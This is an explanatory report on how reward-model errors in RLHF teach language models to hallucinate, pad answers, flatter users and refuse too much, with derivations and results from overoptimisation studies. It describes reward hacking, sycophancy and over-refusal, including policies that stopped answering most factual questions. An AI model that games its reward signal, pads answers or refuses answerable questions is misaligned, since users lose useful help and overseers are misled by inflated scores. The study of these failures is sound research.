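# How errors in reward models teach language models to hallucinate, pad their answers and refuse too much

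## How a reward model is trained and how its errors reach the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that score well with a second model, the reward model, which has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer. The language model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives every available action a probability. For a chatbot, the actions are whole answers to a prompt. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

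Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect these preferences and train a reward model to generalise from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method as a response to problems whose goals are hard to specify. The rest of the training is then guided by the reward model's scores instead of people's own judgments. Where the scores are wrong about truth, helpfulness or harm, training can reinforce the mistake. Researchers have blamed such mistakes for hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), for answers padded until they are less useful, and for over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request as if it were harmful. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and weighing it requires some understanding of how the training works.

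### From comparisons to scores

A typical project starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, people read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. To turn a pile of picks into scores, developers use a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

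$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A wins half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two, and 95% when it leads by three.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It is trained on pairs of answers with a known winner, and training lowers the average of −log *P*(winner beats loser). This loss is 0.31 for a pair if the model scores the winner one point above the loser. If it scores the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31 and training corrects the model more strongly.

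This procedure does not record why an answer won. A rater may have picked it because it was correct or because it looked thorough, and the data are the same either way. The reward model therefore gives higher scores for any trait that correlates with winning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples of traits that are easy for a reward model to pick up and for a policy to produce.

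Reward models also make plainer mistakes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) scored many answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known solutions. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and a fair number of correct answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. To get clean test pairs despite this overlap, the researchers kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least two points higher.

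Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they rank correctly. During training, a reward model scores answers from the current policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if those answers differ much from the ones in a public benchmark, accuracy on the benchmark may be misleading.

### From scores to a new policy

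The next step raises the policy's average score, with a brake on how far the policy may move. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer and π₀ the model as it stood before this stage, most often the SFT model. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π₀), the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the starting model found unlikely. The number β sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

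This problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof: set the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. What comes out is that log(π/π₀) must equal *r*/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

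So the best policy by this standard gives each answer its starting probability times exp(score/β), divided by the total *Z* so that the probabilities again sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives a truthful one 70% of the time and an invented one 30% of the time. The judge wrongly scores the invented answer 1 and the truthful answer 0. With β at 0.5, the invented answer's weight is 0.30 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the truthful answer's weight stays at 0.70. Dividing by their sum gives the invented answer a probability of about 76%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the invented answer's probability rises to about 98%.

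A one-point gap is not a wild error. In Bradley–Terry terms it is a forecast that people would pick the invented answer 73% of the time, which is 2.7 to 1. The penalised optimum raises those odds to the power 1/β before applying them, so at β = 0.2 a moderate lean goes in and near-certainty comes out. (The size of a "point" is a matter of convention. Double all the scores and double β, and the optimum is unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores beside it.)

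Real training only approximates this optimum, and there are several routes to it.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to whether its score beat the forecast of a separate "value" network. It clips updates that would move a probability too far in one go. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective.
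- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It turns the formula for the optimum around, so that β log(π/π₀) serves as the score, and fits the policy straight to the human comparisons. A bias in the comparisons then reaches the policy without passing through a separate reward model.
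- Best-of-N sampling trains nothing at all: draw N answers, score them, and return the top one. Researchers often use it as a cheap stand-in for training, because a larger N leans harder on the scores much as a smaller β does.

The score need not come from a reward model either. Here, "judge" means whatever supplies the score. Many developers prompt an existing language model with grading instructions and have it compare or rate the answers, which is far cheaper than paying people. In mathematics and programming, the judge is often a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, and in some experiments it is a fixed scoring rule. The algebra above applies to all of these judges because it doesn't depend on how the score is produced.

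### Which errors get through

Errors in a reward model matter only when they differ between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model overrates every answer to a medical question by three points. In the two-answer example, both weights and their total *Z* are multiplied by the same factor, so the policy stays at 70 to 30. GRPO removes such an error sooner, when it subtracts the group average. Reward-model training cannot detect the error because, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to all the scores leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

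Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when such an error spreads a bad habit. Sycophancy, their subject, is agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. Let *M₁* be the average of exp(score/β) among answers with the trait, and *M₀* the same average among answers without it. Then

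$$\text{change in share}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1-M_0)}{Z}$$

For the example at β = 0.5, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92, or about 0.46, the rise from 30% to 76%. The trait becomes more common if and only if *M₁* exceeds *M₀*.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) offers some protection. Shapira and colleagues observe that when a model is already confident of its answer, whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify. But this protection weakens as β falls. If the invented answer starts with a probability of one in a thousand instead of 30%, and the error is still one point, its probability at the optimum is 0.7% with β = 0.5 but 13% with β = 0.2.

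*M₁* and *M₀* are averages of exponentials, so a few very high scores can dominate them. This is the main reason a judge that is nearly always right can still mislead a policy. Suppose every truthful answer scores 1. Of the invented answers, 95% score 0 and the other 5% score 3 because the judge overrates some quirk in their wording. This judge puts the truthful answer first in 95% of comparisons and gives truthful answers a far higher average score (1 against 0.15). The table gives the share of invented answers at the optimum, from the same start of 30%.

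| β | Judge that always overrates the invented answer by one point | Judge that is right in 95% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 99.8% |

With weak optimisation, the mostly accurate reward model leads the policy to fabricate less. If optimisation is strong, the policy ends up producing almost nothing but answers with the quirk. Past some point, then, the score rises while quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation. An evaluation that draws answers from the starting model would find the quirk in only 1.5% of them. Real training may never reach the optimum, because PPO and GRPO can reinforce only the answers they sample. But they sample many, and once a quirky answer has scored well, the policy produces more like it.

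An accurate reward model can also train a policy slowly, because accuracy measures only whether the model ranks answers correctly, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that when a perfectly accurate reward model gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores, true quality can improve arbitrarily slowly. A much less accurate model with larger differences between scores can improve it faster. Their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this result. A reward model's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how good the trained policy will be.

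A related effect is that the top-scoring candidate out of many has, on average, a score that is too high, because scoring errors in its favour helped it rank first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces it to work by Harrison and March in 1984 and Smith and Winkler in 2006. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), if N answers are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score is about 1.5 points too high for N = 10 and 2.5 points too high for N = 100. This can happen even when a model performs well on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns statistical decisions in general and not language models, constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and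 calibrated on its historical data. The option this model ranks best is nevertheless worthless, because the search for the best option leads to a region where the data were sparse.

Random error of this kind affects scores more than behaviour. If several answers are equally good, the one that wins by luck has an inflated score but is no worse than the rest. A policy learns a habit from the error only if the error favours answers with the same trait across many prompts. Lambert gives a rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while preference data from AI judges have low noise and high bias. The bias in AI judges' data is worrying because it does not average out over thousands of prompts, as noise tends to. Lambert lists favouring long answers and favouring the judge's own style among the known biases of AI judges.

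The KL penalty limits these effects but doesn't eliminate them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) claims that the penalty fails when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The 95% judge in the table has a similar but milder problem. Lambert reports that many teams training reasoning models have dropped the penalty because their runs grew longer and their rewards (often a check on the final answer) seemed harder to exploit. Dropping the penalty corresponds to β going to zero in the formula, where only the top-scoring answers keep any probability.

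A language model is reward hacking when it gets a higher score from the reward model without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition in their survey, requiring true quality to fall while the score rises. The broader definition is more useful for padded answers, which may be no better than short ones without being worse. Under either definition, reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat. In the two-answer example, it resulted from multiplication alone.

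### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, but Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) warn in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that RLHF research uses the word in more than one sense.

A reward model is calibrated if its Bradley–Terry forecasts match how often people prefer each answer. For example, it is calibrated at a gap of one point if people choose the higher-scoring answer in about 730 of 1,000 pairs with that gap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. This result applies only while the policy's scores stay within the range the check covered. In the reward models that Thies and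 colleagues examined, calibration correlated closely, but not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy.

A language model is calibrated when the confidence it expresses in its answers matches how often they are correct. For example, about ninety of every hundred answers it labels "90% sure" should be correct. A model is overconfident when its answers are correct less often than its expressed confidence implies.

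A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to human choices and still be wrong about the truth. If raters prefer the invented answer 73% of the time, a one-point lead for that answer is the calibrated score, yet training at β = 0.2 produces a policy that gives it 98% of the time. The term "miscalibrated judge" is therefore best used for any judge whose scores systematically differ from the quality they are meant to measure, even if it predicts people's votes well. Training in this example also harms the language model's own calibration. The 70–30 split before training carried some information about how unsure the model was, but the 98% afterwards reflects the judge's scores, and reading it as confidence in the facts would be badly misleading.

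### What it takes to blame the judge

To show that a reward model caused a fault in a language model, one has to establish that the reward model makes errors, that training on its scores changes the language model's behaviour, and that the errors cause the change.

Proving that a reward model is in error requires an outside standard, such as known solutions or careful human checks, applied to the kind of answers the language model actually produces. Comparing the language model's answers to the same prompts before and after training shows whether its behaviour changed. It is harder to show that the error caused the change, because a finished chatbot differs in many ways from the model it was built from. The example answers it was trained on, its optimiser and the instructions its developer places before every conversation may each produce the same symptom. Lambert calls it an open question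 which errors in the training process cause which failures, and lists candidates including a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, one that overfits its data, and faulty optimisation of the language model. More persuasive evidence comes from changing only the reward model's error, or the weight that training puts on it, and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

Shapira and colleagues regarded the earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational. They took factual questions, added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 128 replies to each prompt, instructing the model to agree with the user in half of them and to correct the user in the other half. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This shows that reward models can favor sycophantic replies, but the study tested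 only replies written under these instructions.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the direction of that gap and applied best-of-N sampling with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophantic picks became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. Increasing N does not alter the language model and changes only how strongly the scores influence which answer is selected, so another cause is unlikely. The evidence is weaker for actual training. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor, as the theory predicts, but comparing two finished models cannot isolate the effect of the reward model's error. The researchers also derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level, but left testing it in training to future work.

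## Training against a simulated human whose preferences are known

Overoptimisation is expensive to observe with real people, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on answers ranked by the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They could use the large model to score as many answers as they needed, so they could track true quality, in this artificial sense, throughout the process. Much of the later work copies this design.

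The large "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF. The small "proxy" models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the winner. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

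One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to one about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the findings are about averages over many prompts.

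### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model untouched, but the answers it returns follow a new distribution, whose KL distance from the old one has a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws its density is N*u*^(N−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

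$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. The best of 10 answers is 1.4 nats from the starting policy, the best of 100 is 3.6 and the best of 1,000 is 5.9. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Language models sometimes give the same answer twice, so the formula is strictly an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a tighter estimate.

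### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against *d*, the square root of the KL distance. The square root is a natural scale here: if scores are normally distributed, the best of N beats the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations, and log N is roughly the KL distance. Two formulas fitted the average gold score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

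(The paper writes α and β for *a* and *b*, but this report already uses β for the weight of the KL penalty.) Each optimisation method has its own *a* and *b*. Roughly, *a* is how fast true quality rises at first, and *b* is how strongly the curve bends back down.

The two coefficients plausibly measure different faults in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the real share of any gain is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. Such noise makes *a* smaller than the proxy's scores would suggest, but it can't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on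 cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The best-of-N gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a value of *a*²/(4*b*). The gain falls back to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the KL distance is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), with a value of *b*e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*). The coefficients in this table are illustrative.

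| Method | *a* | *b* | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.15 | 11 | 1.67 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.15 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |

In the first row, the gain peaks when choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would disappear entirely at the best of about 200 billion, which is more than anyone will sample. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its peak is also very sensitive to *b*. Cutting *b* by a quarter moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

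The best-of-N formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and its predictions held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but its slope is infinite at zero, so it probably fails for very small KL distances. KL distance is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL distance for the same improvement, yet the methods looked similar when plotted by proxy score.

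### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave later and higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, *a* was the same for every proxy size and *b* shrank as the proxy grew, so a bigger reward model helped only by delaying the decline. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The comparison covered only these two policy sizes.

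With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. (Guessing gives 0.693.) Above the 2,000 threshold, more comparisons brought higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law describing the effect.

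*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the highest gold score best-of-N could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000. The curve explains 97–99% of the variation when labels are noise-free, although plain log M fits practically as well for the smallest proxy. The larger datasets contained more prompts, so they were also more varied.

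Their theory explains the shape. In a simplified model where gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the starting one can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, the comparisons contain too little information to support further real gains, and any additional proxy score is error.

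The rise and fall replicates well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, though for best-of-N they had trouble seeing it until they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with another family of models under PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

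Studies agree less on how far quality falls. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty on during reinforcement learning, and the gold score leveled off. By the end of training, 41–66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, but the gold score was at most a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak. Users of such a model would lose little, while a developer watching the proxy score would believe the model was still improving.

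Retraining the proxy on fresh data also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining it *k* times during optimisation should add *b d* log *k* to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold model and found that overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, though the improvement began to level off after three.

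### When a KL penalty protects true quality

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, it acted like stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How often the judge makes enormous errors determines whether a penalty can protect quality in principle. *Catastrophic Goodhart* models the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(*tx*) · P(X > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. If the scores of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model.

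The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold *s* and raise the probability of answers scoring above it to *c*/*s*. However high *s* is, the average score goes up by about *c* or more. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\log\frac{c/s}{P(X>s)}$$

Suppose a policy gives its usual answers 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives one that the reward model overrates by more than *s* = 1,000, which raises its average reward by about *c* = 1. If the original policy's chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.013 nats, and it approaches zero as *s* rises with *c* fixed. If the chance is e^(−*x*), the divergence is about 0.99 nats, and raising *s* doesn't reduce it. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can therefore earn more reward with almost no KL penalty, while true quality is no better than before.

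The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. According to the paper, it is more likely that score and KL distance will both grow. The theory's reassuring result needs stronger assumptions. Relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality.

The most worrying assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of answer quality. The paper gives an example where the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers get noisy scores, while very good and very bad ones are scored exactly. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores yields average quality.

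Real reward models seem to have light tails. The scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to a chatbot's answers looked close to normal. A search for inputs that it overrates found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. If errors were light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw could not happen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the decline to dependence, with the most overrated answers also tending to be bad ones. Another possibility is that OpenAI's unpublished reward models had heavier tails. Heavy tails can therefore make the penalty fail, but they are probably not the usual cause.

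*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing the KL penalty with one based on a related measure, the Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited score inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Averaging several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a constant times the variance, which penalizes disagreement among the models.

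In best-of-N sampling, all three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels wrong. When labels were noisy, averaging still led to overoptimisation because one model's large overestimate can raise the average, but the other two methods prevented it. Under PPO, those two also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance.

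Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles. They used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels, and measured quality with a larger reward model and a separate prompted language model. They also repeated the pretraining five times, so that some ensembles combined reward models from separate pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles made overoptimisation rarer but did not eliminate it.

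The remaining errors were ones that all five models shared. After training for helpfulness, roughly 50% of answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, an example of length bias, the best-known shared error. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could contradict the source.

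The arithmetic shows why. Write each reward model's score as the true score, plus a bias that all the models share, plus an error of its own:

$$r_i=r^*+\text{bias}+\varepsilon_i$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of their individual errors to a fifth, if those errors are independent, but leaves the bias unchanged. Penalising disagreement or taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bias either, because all the models share it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the average reward, including its bias. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a bias wherever those comparisons don't settle a question. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to reveal uncertainty about close calls, but not about answers far from the training data,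 where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes the policy towards these distant answers.

### What the simulated human leaves out

In this design the gold model is right by definition, whereas real labellers misjudge facts and are swayed by confident prose. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because they measured the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

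The riddle shows how large the second gap can be. The proxy picked an answer about a pothole from among 30,000. That answer's gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge", so it was the better answer by the experiment's own standard.

The sample answers that Coste and colleagues printed show something similar. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model rambled, repeated itself and mentioned commuter rail lines that don't exist. Policies trained on the two cautious ensembles were more readable, but one put Seattle-Tacoma airport about 43 miles away and the other put it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly a dozen miles south. A single prompt and a small model don't prove much, but these two policies made factual errors even though their gold scores had held up.

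Gold models trained on human choices also have limits. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model for creative writing on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen. They point out that this result doesn't establish how accurate the model is on stories written by an optimised policy.

A gold score is also a single number, so a researcher can see from it that answers got worse, but not whether they became padded, false or evasive. Wang, Du and colleagues looked at some of this detail by testing their policies on factual questions and on 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. They had two proxies, one built on the Qwen language model and one on Llama. Both were 79.8% accurate and had labels from the same gold models.

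| Policy | Trained against | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | nothing yet (SFT only) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | nothing yet (SFT only) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

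The two proxies produced opposite faults. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy already scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details more often, although their rate was already high before training. Policies trained on the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The proxies differed in both base model and amount of training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

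None of the policies became much more or less likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. The gold models gave agreeing answers much lower scores, but neither proxy scored them much differently from other answers, so training had little to reinforce.

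## Longer answers mistaken for better ones

Researchers can study length bias without a simulated human because they can measure length directly. They usually count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Researchers on early RLHF projects noticed that answers grew longer during training, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the reward model was responsible.

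They used language models from the Llama family with 7 billion parameters and three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies under different instructions, for instance to be unhelpful, and the instructions determined the winner.

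For each dataset, an SFT model was optimised with PPO against a reward model trained on that dataset. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of similar length

All three reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so a policy could gain by writing more or by writing better. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the trained policy with the SFT model inside each band:

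$$\text{gain not due to length}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_{\text{PPO},b}-\bar r_{\text{SFT},b}\right)$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b*, counting both models, and *N* is the total. Suppose the SFT model's 100-token answers average 0 points and its rare 220-token answers average 0.8. A policy that always writes 220 tokens and averages 0.8 scores almost 0.8 points higher than the SFT model overall, but no higher within the 220-token band.

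On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the gain in score was not due to length, compared with 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length on WebGPT rose to only 15.1%. The Stack figure may be too high, because the SFT answers there were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

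A gain "due to length" may still be real. It means that the new answers scored about as well as the SFT model's own answers of that length. Those longer answers may have been better than its short ones, but the reward model's scores can't show whether they were.

### Length as the only reward

The next experiment threw the reward model away. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

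$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

This reward is 1 for an answer of the target length *L* and falls steadily to 0 for an empty answer or one twice as long as the target. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won, with average length in brackets.

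| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length as the reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length as the reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. Whatever the learned reward models captured about content, these raters detected no improvement over a token counter.

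The simulated raters may also favour length. They came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which found that they chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. On Stack, all four methods produced answers of roughly 250 tokens and won 57–59% of comparisons, so a preference for length could explain all of those wins.

Length alone can't explain the results on the other two datasets. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length reward did, yet it won only about half the time. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer but less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of reaching the target length, such as repetition, because the SFT model gives such text a low probability. The policy then has to reach the target with text the SFT model might have written, which tends to mean adding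 more description.

### Tracing the bias to the reward model

If PPO caused the lengthening, changing PPO should stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried a heavier KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards, and leaving long answers out of the updates. Some runs failed to raise the reward at all. In the rest, the reward was always lower than under standard PPO. Answers were usually shorter too (120–128 tokens on WebGPT instead of 230), but always longer than the SFT model's.

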